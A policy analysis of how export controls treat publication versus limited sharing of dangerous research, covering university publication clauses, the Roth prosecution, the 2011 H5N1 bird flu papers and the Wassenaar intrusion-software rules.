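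The second version adds one sentence that lets the company block publication if it believes the results could help someone build a weapon. The laboratory is no longer free to publish, so its results are subject to the EAR even if the company never objects. The university needs a license before the student can see the process data, and BIS may refuse it. While the university waits, it has to keep her away from the relevant files and meetings. The four Americans can carry on as before. If the company gives up its veto after reading the final draft, the exclusion returns, but by then the student may have lost a year.

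The added sentence is the only part of either contract that could keep a dangerous process from being published, and it also triggers the license requirement. That requirement penalizes limited sharing, and it applies as soon as the laboratory signs, before anyone knows whether the research will produce anything dangerous.

### University policies on publication clauses

The University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information* tells staff that the university may not accept limits on publication or foreign participation in a research award, because the university wants to keep its research "fundamental." Employees also may not agree to such limits in side deals, even orally. Research loses that status if a sponsor reviewing a draft will consider whether to withhold the results.

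Other universities give similar instructions. William & Mary warns that a side deal between a researcher and a sponsor can expose the researcher and the university to penalties. Louisiana Tech University (2019) gives its staff a contract checklist that allows sponsor review but not sponsor approval. The university also tells staff to try to negotiate different language when a clause threatens the exclusion.

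Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), a faculty senate resolution still in force, bans research that requires secrecy. A project generally counts as secret if an outside sponsor is likely to delay publication for more than 90 days. The vice provost can approve a longer delay, but the contract must let the researcher publish within a defined period. According to the university's export-control guidance, *Export Controls Decision Tree*, publication restrictions may also disqualify a project as "fundamental research" and limit who can take part.

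Harvard University's *Openness in Research* (2014) bars funding from any sponsor whose permission the researcher would need to publish. Sponsors get up to 30 days to read a draft and cannot demand changes. Harvard allows rare exceptions, including for sensitive technology "where the immediate distribution of research results would be inappropriate." That exception would let Harvard accept a clause meant to prevent misuse, but it would not preserve the exclusion from export controls, so Harvard might still need licenses for foreign members of the project.

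Export law did not create these policies. Stanford adopted its resolution 16 years before NSDD-189, and Harvard's policy builds on a faculty committee report from 1974. Both universities would probably refuse most publication vetoes even if the law were neutral. The exclusion adds a legal burden to accepting a veto, which matters most when a university might otherwise make an exception.

In the years after 2001, a joint task force set up by two associations of research universities, AAU and COGR, reported a significant increase in awards in which sponsors restricted publication or required approval for foreign researchers. In 2010 the Defense Department issued a memorandum to limit its own use of restrictions on fundamental research, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to contracts between universities and industry.

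### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution of an American professor for sharing controlled research concerned work that was never open. J. Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and was a minority owner of a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies. In 2004 the Air Force hired the company to develop plasma actuators, devices that use electrically charged gas to control the flight of small military drones, and Roth worked on the project as a consultant. The Sixth Circuit's appeal opinion, *United States v. Roth* (2011), describes what happened next.

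Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase of the work was subject to export controls. The contract also incorporated federal rules that barred foreign nationals from the project. He nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. The company's project head, a former student of Roth's, objected to Dai. They agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it, but Dai eventually gained access to the weekly reports. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to test equipment built for the project.

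When Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai, an administrator sent Roth to the university's export-control officer, Robin Witherspoon. Roth told her that the subject of the research was in the public domain and therefore exempt. Witherspoon concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase to China, where he was about to lecture. Roth went in May 2006, carrying a paper copy of one report and electronic copies of others. He also had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's e-mail account.

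In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, 15 of exporting military items or services without a license, and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, as Brzezinski and Brackett report. On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not military because the tests he worked on were to use a commercial aircraft. The Sixth Circuit held that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to show he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the munitions list. Roth asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling on what he had to know, and Export Law Blog described the result as pretty much the end of the road for him.

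Roth was prosecuted under the ITAR, and he did not argue on appeal that the fundamental research exclusion protected him. That argument would have been weak, because under an ITAR rule quoted by Oklahoma State University, government-funded university research does not count as fundamental if specific access and dissemination controls apply to its results. Roth also ignored restrictions he had accepted, which makes him very different from a scientist who withholds a dangerous finding out of caution. But the case still matters to universities because it shows that once a project is restricted, a professor who shares its data with his own students can be committing a crime.

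### Arguments about the exclusion

Defenders of the exclusion argue that open research helps the United States more than it helps rivals. The 1985 directive called the free exchange of ideas a vital part of American science. The exclusion also helps universities recruit, because a laboratory can promise a foreign student full access to its work without first asking the government. It is fairly easy to apply, since an administrator can often tell from a project's contract whether it qualifies, without assessing every result against a technical control list.

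Critics think openness now gives too much to China. The National Association of Scholars, a conservative-leaning academic group, called on Congress to act against technology transfers through joint and "fundamental" research (*NAS Urges Congress to Target Universities in Order to Stop Technology Transfers*). In 2024 two House committees proposed banning all research collaboration with the highest-risk Chinese entities, including those tied to the military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panels Call for More Guardrails on Research With China* (2024). Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) reports that House investigators have also pointed to a Stanford professor with about 58 joint publications that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 of which involved a Chinese research center on the US government's trade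 blacklist.

The Corson panel's finding is weak evidence against these critics because it concerned the Soviet Union more than 40 years ago. The Stanford figures show close collaboration, but they don't show how much China learned from it beyond what it could have read in the published papers. Neither criticism covers the penalty a laboratory faces if it wants to withhold something.

### New limits on research partners in 2025 and 2026

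The exclusion was still in force in March 2026, when Mayer Brown reviewed the pressure on it. Rather than change it, the government has mostly tightened the conditions on research money. In September 2025 members of Congress introduced the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, which would bar federal funds for fundamental research with many Chinese institutions. An unsuccessful amendment to the annual defense bill would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any work for designated foreign entities.

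The Pentagon has gone further on its own authority. In January 2026, the Department of War announced in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* a security initiative for fundamental research. By April, its awards for such research prohibited collaboration with any entity on a US restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). A bill introduced in May would write the department's changes into law. The department later ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships or risk losing their federal funding. In October, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that institutions had cut ties in response.

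The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, has proposed its own restrictions on international partnerships. It has dropped some of its most controversial ideas, but research groups say the rest could still discourage useful collaborations (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

A university that follows the Pentagon's ban probably keeps the exclusion under the EAR. Section 734.8 allows for government limits on who may take part in research, as long as the researchers comply with them and remain free to publish. A Chinese laboratory on a restricted list therefore cannot join a Pentagon-funded project but can read the resulting paper.

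## The 2011 bird flu papers and later rules on gain-of-function research

In 2011 and 2012, two research groups agreed to withhold parts of their results because the details might help someone start a pandemic. The groups had planned to publish their papers openly, and American export law exempts open publication. Once they accepted limits on who could read the papers, export controls applied in both the United States and the Netherlands.

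The papers described gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Much of this work is harmless, but the term usually refers to experiments that make a virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do them to learn which changes to watch for in nature. But the altered organism could escape from the laboratory, or someone could repeat the work to cause harm.

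H5N1 is a strain of influenza that spreads easily among birds. People rarely catch it, and nearly always from infected poultry. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread easily between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to investigate, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each group produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for humans.

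Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*, a British one.

### The first recommendation

NIH staff recognized how dangerous the results might be only when they learned what the manuscripts contained. They referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government on research that could be misused. In November 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing the papers in full. Its acting chairman, Paul Keim, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the board then recommended, by a split vote, publishing redacted versions (*Biological Security*, 2012). These would include the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments.

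The board had never made such a recommendation before. It also urged the government to find a secure way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. The journals agreed to consider redaction only if the government found such a way, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the written testimony of Fauci (2012), who headed the NIH institute that had funded the work. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, promised to try.

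None of this was binding. The department had no authority over publishers, and a journal had ignored it in an earlier dispute over a sensitive paper. Under the policy President Reagan set in 1985, the recognized way to keep fundamental research secret was to classify it, and the government did not classify these papers.

### Why the restricted version never circulated

The government had no system for sharing part of a paper with approved readers. Steinbruner, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and told the board that the government would need such a system. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that his advice did not lead to any action. Keim said that working out how to distribute the details was "not our job."

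*Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), an April NPR story carried by WRVO, reports that export law kept the scientists from freely sharing the information with colleagues overseas while publication was on hold. The board wanted foreign experts at its second meeting, in March 2012, so the American and Dutch governments had to issue special licenses before those experts could read the revised manuscripts. The experts could see only paper copies, which they had to hand back.

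In *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations*, Orr, a BIS biologist, advised other laboratories to assess, before starting a project, whether it might drift from published research into unpublished, controlled technology.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that members had heard in March that "various legal and security impediments" made it impossible to share the papers with only some people. That seemed to leave full publication or none, which NPR called "one big reason" the board changed its mind. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), written that November, is less definite. It records that officials had not yet identified a mechanism for limited sharing but were still exploring one. The department eventually rejected the idea as infeasible for these two papers.

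Most of the obstacles that the Congressional Research Service lists have little to do with export licenses. Someone would have had to define which information to restrict, store it, vet every scientist who later asked for it, and punish leaks. Another obstacle was that researchers had already discussed some of the findings at seminars and conferences.

International agreements were another difficulty. Countries share flu samples with foreign laboratories partly in return for the benefits of the research, under an arrangement that the WHO oversees. The bird flu experiments had used virus material from Vietnam and Indonesia. In February 2012, a WHO expert group favored full publication, and the WHO concluded that restricting the results would probably make countries less willing to send samples.

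Export law was therefore an obstacle to the restricted version, but probably not the decisive one. The licenses for the March meeting show that governments could approve sharing with a few named readers, but a worldwide network with a changing membership would have needed many more licenses. Even if Congress had exempted the network from export control, the government would still have had to find someone to run it, decide whom to admit and satisfy the countries that supplied samples.

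The case is still a clear example of the penalty on limited sharing, which required licenses when full publication in the United States did not. The scientists had wanted to publish from the start, so the penalty was not what led them to do it. It did affect the officials and advisers who were looking for a safer option.

### The reversal of March 2012

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, by a unanimous vote, and the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications, by a vote of 12 to 6.

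The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not appear to help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials monitor the virus in nature. Withholding the information could also damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning depends on.

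The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately. To them, his viruses appeared as harmful as the natural strain, which often kills people. They also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutation data. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his group had worked with less virulent strains.

The majority did not include export control among its stated reasons, although the findings say that a system for controlled access raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues." Both sides said the government urgently needed such a system for future papers.

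Keim gave the senators another explanation. Intelligence officials had briefed the board in secret, and many members came away believing that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse. They also heard that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences, because some agreements on influenza research were fragile. Keim thought the briefing greatly affected the outcome, and acknowledged that members could not check the assumptions behind it.

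One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the process was biased toward finding a way out of a difficult situation. Keim agreed that the witness list was biased, because the main speakers were the researchers who wanted their work published, but he thought the board had questioned them hard enough to compensate.

The department accepted the new advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) wrote that the decision took account of US law, international obligations and an analysis of risks and benefits, but he did not say which laws mattered or how much.

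### The Dutch license

Fouchier still could not send his revised paper to *Science*. On April 19, three Dutch ministers explained why in a letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). EU law required a license to export detailed information on developing or producing certain dangerous microbes. The manuscript contained such information, so Fouchier needed a license before submitting it to the journal. He also needed one for a third manuscript, which he had written with Kawaoka and a British scientist.

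The Dutch government had a practical reason to act before Fouchier submitted the paper to *Science*, because it could control what left Rotterdam but not what an American editor did with it afterward. Fouchier told NPR that the journal would have a First Amendment right to publish the paper once he had formally submitted it.

Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for foreign trade, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that this was not a ban on publication, only a requirement that the document have an export license. But in March a Dutch newspaper had reported that Bleker thought the government could prevent publication by refusing a license, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. A refusal would have much the same effect as a ban for a scientist who wanted to publish in an American journal.

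Many Dutch officials had wanted to block the paper outright but had no legal power to do so. They turned to export control because it was their only legal means of assessing the risk, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier at first planned to submit the paper without a license, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He eventually applied for one under protest.

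On April 23 the government brought together 30 experts in health, science and security to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. Four days later Bleker told parliament he had decided to grant the license, partly because of the NSABB's favorable advice. *Science* published Fouchier's paper on June 22, about seven weeks after Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature*. The license dispute probably explains only part of that gap, since Fouchier's paper also needed more revision.

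### The two exemptions in court

Erasmus took the government to court to overturn the principle that scientists need export licenses for their papers. It relied on two exemptions in the EU regulation. One covers basic scientific research, which the regulation defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective." The other covers information in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he was trying to understand how the virus spreads between mammals, and that his methods were already well known.

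In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government on both points. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal," so the work went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. It also held that Fouchier had combined public techniques to obtain something new, so the result was not in the public domain. Newscana's *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), an opinion piece, ridiculed the reasoning on basic research for treating Fouchier as though he had intended to use the virus rather than understand it.

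That criticism has some merit. Most experiments have an immediate practical goal, such as growing a crystal or altering a gene, even when the scientist's purpose is to answer a basic question. If an immediate goal is enough to make research applied, little laboratory work is basic. But Fouchier had weakened his case by also promoting the study as useful for surveillance and for developing vaccines and drugs. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* found that the scope of the basic-research exemption was also disputed in the United States.

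The court's argument about the public domain was stronger, because the recipe that combined the methods had not been published, even if each method had. The European Commission's 2021 guide likewise denies the exemption to work that an author only intends to publish.

In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. Erasmus had applied for and received a license, so it had nothing left to dispute, and the lower court should not have taken the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government was entitled to require a license.

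The Dutch government told parliament that the decision left its export control system intact. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed by Arms Control Law, agreed that scientists should assume they still needed licenses. To have a court settle the question, a scientist would have to bring a case before applying for a license or after being refused one. The case could take years, which is a lot to ask of someone with a paper to publish.

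The rulings also left it unclear whether a paper needs a license if it appears in a Dutch journal. Formally, the author exports nothing by sending a manuscript to an editor in the same country, but readers abroad may have it within minutes of publication. The same problem arises at conferences. Fouchier announced his first results at a meeting in Malta in September 2011, months before the dispute over the license.

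KNAW, the Dutch academy of sciences, advised the government on how to judge such research. It proposed a permanent committee that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The government declined in October 2014, saying its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices belonged to the government and that misuse of research raised questions beyond export control.

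### The same journey under American rules

Kawaoka also had to send his paper abroad, from Wisconsin to a British journal. By April 2012 the US government had lifted its export restrictions on the research, according to Fouchier, while the Dutch government had not. Kawaoka needed no license under the EAR once he was free to publish. The two papers reported comparable findings, but only Fouchier needed a government's permission to send his to the publisher.

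As the Dutch government interpreted its law, Fouchier needed a license to send the details either to one foreign colleague or to *Science*, so the law gave him no advantage for choosing publication over limited sharing. This requirement also lets export officials delay or stop a scientific paper. In the United States, the free-speech objections would be stronger for an article in ordinary English than they were for encryption code.

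The Dutch case barely tested this approach. The government granted the license within days of its expert meeting, after the NSABB had recommended publication, so nobody found out whether a refusal would have survived in court or whether Fouchier would have obeyed it.

### American rules on funding

While the Dutch relied on export control, the United States began to review experiments before paying for them. On March 29, 2012, the day the NSABB opened its second meeting, the White House released a policy on "dual use research of concern," biological research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded on certain dangerous microbes and toxins for seven kinds of experiment. For each worrying project, the agency had to agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk. If the plan wasn't enough, the agency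 could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or end the funding.

NIH's first review covered 785 projects. It classed ten as research of concern, seven of which involved influenza.

The policy could itself subject a laboratory's research to export controls. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2013 that a plan requiring government review before publication, or limiting who received the results, might disqualify a project from the fundamental research exclusion. The 2016 wording of the exclusion eased this problem for voluntary government review, but probably not for binding promises to withhold results.

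In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two other respiratory viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals. After the 2015 ruling, the Dutch government told parliament that the considerations behind an export license were comparable to those the United States was then weighing when awarding funds.

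Wolinetz (2024), a science-policy consultant, told a Senate committee that American oversight by then consisted of overlapping laws, regulations, policies and guidelines. In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace the earlier ones on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The new policy, due to take effect a year later, divided the research into two categories. The first covered worrying experiments on a longer list of microbes and toxins. The second covered work likely to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, such as a virus altered to spread more easily among people. A federal department had to review any such project in the second category before funding it.

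President Trump ordered the 2024 policy replaced on May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also told them to suspend funding for such research elsewhere, at least until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and strengthen enforcement, but it missed the deadline. Under the order, an institution that breaks the new terms can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

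### Whether funding rules remove the reward for publishing

A rule about experiments applies before there is anything to publish. If a laboratory needs approval to test whether a virus could become more contagious, it needs that approval whether it plans to publish the results, share them with a few colleagues or keep them secret. A laboratory that skips the review is not excused if it publishes the paper afterward, and it still needs approval if another group has published a paper. If the agency refuses and the laboratory complies, the dangerous details never exist, so nobody has to decide who may read them.

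Such a review could have flagged the bird flu experiments, because Fouchier had asked NIH for money to find out whether H5N1 could become transmissible through the air. The main risk was visible in that proposal years before the manuscript. Reviewers might still have approved the work, but they would have had time to plan how to communicate the results.

Other discoveries come as a surprise. In 2001 scientists working on pest control accidentally found a way to make mousepox, a relative of smallpox, overcome vaccination in mice. A review of their proposal would probably not have predicted this. Once an unexpected result exists, the export rules apply as before, and the researchers can escape them by publishing. Funding rules therefore make the reward for publishing matter less often, but the reward remains in export law. Dangerous manuscripts seem to be rare. In a statement to a National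 Academies committee, the University of Maryland (2016) noted that the government had asked the NSABB to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade.

Funding rules also have little effect on anyone who doesn't want the money, such as a company that takes no federal grants. When the Congressional Research Service examined the 2012 policy, the federal government paid for about 53% of the basic research and 39% of the applied research done in the United States. NIH had influence over Fouchier's work because it was paying for it, but a foreign laboratory that loses its American grant may continue with money from elsewhere.

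The 2025 order called for a strategy to govern, limit and track dangerous research done in the United States without federal funding, and for proposals to Congress where the government lacked the legal power to do this. One option, which the Congressional Research Service had described in 2013, is to license the scientists and laboratories that do the most dangerous experiments, whoever pays for them. Some scientists warned that licensing would slow research, although many already register to work with certain dangerous microbes. Requiring a license to do an experiment would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment than requiring one to publish it, because the rule would regulate laboratory work and not publication.

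## Software exploits under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Dangerous biology manuscripts are rare, but computer-security researchers regularly need to share dangerous findings with only a few people. When a researcher finds a vulnerability, a flaw that could let an attacker into a program, the company that makes the program needs the details to fix it. Everyone else is usually safer if the details stay private until the flaw is fixed. The researcher may also write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove the danger is real. In 2015 the US government proposed export controls that would have required a license for some of these private reports but not for publishing the same material.

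The proposal was to put into American law a decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of military and dual-use items to control. The group had 41 members in 2015, including the United States and Russia, and adopts changes by consensus each December. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that the Arrangement is not a treaty and depends on each member's own law. China is not a member, though in 2026 it proposed its own controls on AI cyber tools.

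### The entries of 2013

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control large systems for monitoring internet traffic and tools for what they called "intrusion software." According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, they were concerned about the kind of spyware that governments use against people's phones and computers. In a joint comment with other advocacy groups, EFF (2015) traced the controls to French and British government proposals motivated by human rights concerns.

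Software counted as intrusion software only if it was designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The definition excluded several common tools, including debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes.

The entries covered equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also covered the technology (the specific information) needed to develop intrusion software. A spyware company would need a license to export the system that plants and directs its spyware, but not to export the spyware alone. Researchers could still send one another samples of malicious code.

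### The American proposal

The EU's rules took effect at the start of 2015. That May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its own version for public comment in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal would have required a license to export the listed items anywhere except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond exports for the US government. A company would have needed a license even to send a listed tool to its own foreign office.

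BIS also proposed to deny licenses by default for items that had or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The same policy would cover rootkits, which hide deep inside an operating system. BIS wrote that controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers." This phrase worried researchers because much of their work is proprietary until a company has fixed the flaw.

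BIS acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have, though it expected to issue broad licenses. It asked companies how many extra applications they would have to file and whether the rule would interfere with legitimate research.

### Whether private reports would need a license

Researchers saw a perverse result in the proposal. Someone who found a flaw might need a license to report it privately to a foreign software company, but could post it online without one, along with a working exploit that any criminal could download.

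In its answers to frequently asked questions, which EFF quoted, BIS said there were "no restraints on publishing information otherwise subject to control." BIS intended this to reassure researchers, but it also confirmed that the most dangerous way to share an exploit would carry no legal burden.

The claim about private reports was true only in some cases. Dartmouth computer scientist Bratus (2015) reproduced the relevant answers in a comment to BIS. An exploit was itself intrusion software, so a researcher could send it abroad without a license, even if it was a zero-day. Information about the flaw, its causes and how to find it did not need a license either.

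The proposal controlled the know-how for developing exploits, such as how to make one reliably defeat a computer's protections. But a researcher needed no license to send this know-how to the software maker on the understanding that it would become public. The perverse result therefore arose only when both sides meant to keep the know-how secret.

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in water-pump controllers made by a German company. She can send the company a description of the flaw and a working exploit without a license. She can also explain how to build similar exploits for related models if the company will publish the explanation after it fixes them. But if they agree to keep the explanation secret because many old controllers will never get the fix, she needs a license. This precaution triggers the export controls, much as a sponsor's veto over publication does in a university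 contract.

The rule therefore threatened ordinary bug reports less than the broadest version of the complaint suggested. Bratus also overstated the effect on free security tools such as Metasploit and Nmap, whose functions he thought the rule would control. The EAR would not have covered versions that anyone could download and pass on, although it might have covered a company's unpublished tool with the same functions.

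Critics had good reasons to be dissatisfied with BIS's answers. EFF noted that many reports to software makers never become public, or do so only in part. Bratus gave the example of industrial control systems, whose owners may be unable to protect them quickly and so want the details kept quiet. His group had studied devices for the electricity grid, and could get access to them only by signing a confidentiality agreement. The exemption for material that is going to be public did not help with such work.

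Bratus also argued that sending the exploit without the know-how would lead to poor repairs. A company that doesn't understand how an attack works may block only the example it received and leave the underlying flaw in place. He pointed to public records of flaws that companies first rated as minor, then as critical after several exchanges with the researchers.

BIS's answers also seemed inconsistent. It said a researcher could send a working exploit without a license, but that information on preparing an exploit for delivery was controlled. EFF could not see how anyone could send an exploit without risking sharing the controlled information. BIS was unclear about zero-days too. It said the presumption against granting licenses concerned delivery tools, but the proposed text applied it to all the listed items, including technology.

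### Comments from companies and researchers

Google (2015) told BIS that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. It has offices in many countries, and it thought the rule could cover e-mails, bug-tracking systems and some in-person conversations. BIS had given an assurance that information about the causes of a flaw would be free of controls, but Google did not trust it. Google asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports controlled information to a manufacturer to get a flaw fixed.

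Other objections concerned testing and defense. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, described to Bratus an American company whose foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Headquarters owns a suitable testing tool but needs a license to send it. Arce thought getting the license could take from days to several weeks, during which attackers could use the flaw. Bratus added that some exploits are defensive. Cisco had released one that attacked a piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their files.

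Great Scott Gadgets (2015), a small company, complained that BIS's answers were hardly clearer than the rule they were meant to explain. BIS had said that the entries did not cover programs that update themselves, but Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* found its reasoning unconvincing.

Unclear controls can also discourage publication. A post on the security blog ADD / XOR / ROL (2015) argued that governments could discourage public research without enforcing the rules. Threatpost's *UK Student’s Research a Wassenaar Casualty* (2015) reported that Grant Wilcox, a student in Britain, where the controls were already in force, gave them as one reason for not publishing exploits from his dissertation. Wilcox may have been more cautious than the law required, since the entries did not cover exploits themselves. This is a single case, and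 the controls were only one of his reasons, but it suggests that a publication exemption does little to encourage release if people don't trust it.

Some critics wanted BIS to revise the controls rather than abandon them. Privacy International supported controls on surveillance exports but wanted the rules to depend more on who would use an item and for what. It also asked for clearer wording in the Wassenaar list, so that researchers in every member state would benefit. In their joint comment, EFF and its partners urged BIS to write a narrow rule aimed at human rights abuses and to state plainly that publicly available tools were exempt.

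### The retreat and the changes of 2017

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments on its proposal. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarizes the main complaints: the entries covered too much, the licenses would burden legitimate security work, and the control on know-how could cripple research. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the entries themselves instead of amending its proposal, so any improvement would also reach researchers abroad.

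The members published three main changes in December 2017. They narrowed the entries for tools by replacing "operation" and "communication" with "command and control," which better describes an attacker's equipment. They excluded software that only provides ordinary updates with the owner's permission. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response." Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed the news for a field where the Arrangement had been quite controversial.

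Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means giving the people who deal with a security incident the information they need to remedy it. Neither definition requires publication. The people responsible can include a software maker, a company's own security staff, or an organization that runs a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

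### The American rule and its license exception

In October 2021, BIS issued a new rule, effective March 2022, that adopted the 2017 wording and created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The exception lets people export the listed tools and know-how to most places without applying for a license.

The current text of the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* excludes embargoed countries and, with narrow exceptions, government users in a longer list of countries that includes China. It also excludes private recipients in some of those countries unless they are American subsidiaries, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Nobody may use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

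Most foreign students and employees inside the United States can now work with the controlled know-how, because the limit on private recipients does not apply to deemed exports. Bratus had worried about their access in 2015, since many of his graduate students were foreign.

BIS estimated that the new rule would lead to only 170 additional license applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. A commenter called the cost a gross underestimate but offered no other figure. BIS had based its estimate partly on shipment records, which are a poor guide to how often engineers e-mail one another technical explanations. Still, the new rule drew just 12 comments, which suggests it had met most of the industry's objections.

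### How the disclosure exemption works

The table shows how the rules treat an American researcher who has an exploit and a detailed explanation of how to develop others like it. It does not cover embargoes, sanctions or exploits designed for military use, which may fall under the ITAR.

| What the researcher does | 2015 proposal | Rule in force in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the exploit and explanation for everyone | No license | No license |
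| Sends only the exploit to a foreign software maker | No license | No license |
| Also sends the maker the explanation, in confidence, so that it can fix the flaw | License, except for Canada | No license |
| Shares the explanation in confidence with a private researcher in France who is not working on a fix | License | No license, under ACE |
| Shares it in confidence with a private researcher in China who is not working on a fix | License | License |

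The exemption removed the penalty on limited sharing where that penalty did the most harm, in reports to the people who can fix a flaw. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that a researcher may send an exploit and the accompanying know-how to a foreign software maker even if neither side will ever publish them, so the researcher no longer has to choose between a license and a promise to publish.

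The exemption for vulnerability disclosure makes reporting an exploit privately as easy as publishing it, but relies on researchers to choose the private route. Because the government did not restrict publication, it avoided the free-speech objections that a license to publish would raise, but it also gained no power to stop a researcher from posting a dangerous exploit. BIS can still check whether a supposed disclosure was genuine, because the 2017 text preserved each government's right to ask.

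### Gaps that remain

The exemption covers only people who are responsible for fixing the problem. According to the Federal Register, two commenters on the 2021 rule objected that researchers also share such information to learn from it or to prevent future attacks. BIS declined to broaden the definitions because, it said, much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' tactics or identifying products with flaws, is not controlled anyway. ACE covers many of the remaining exchanges, but not the one with the researcher in China. If the two researchers intend to publish their results, however, the fundamental research exclusion may free them from the license requirement, in which case the law still favors publishing the results over keeping them private.

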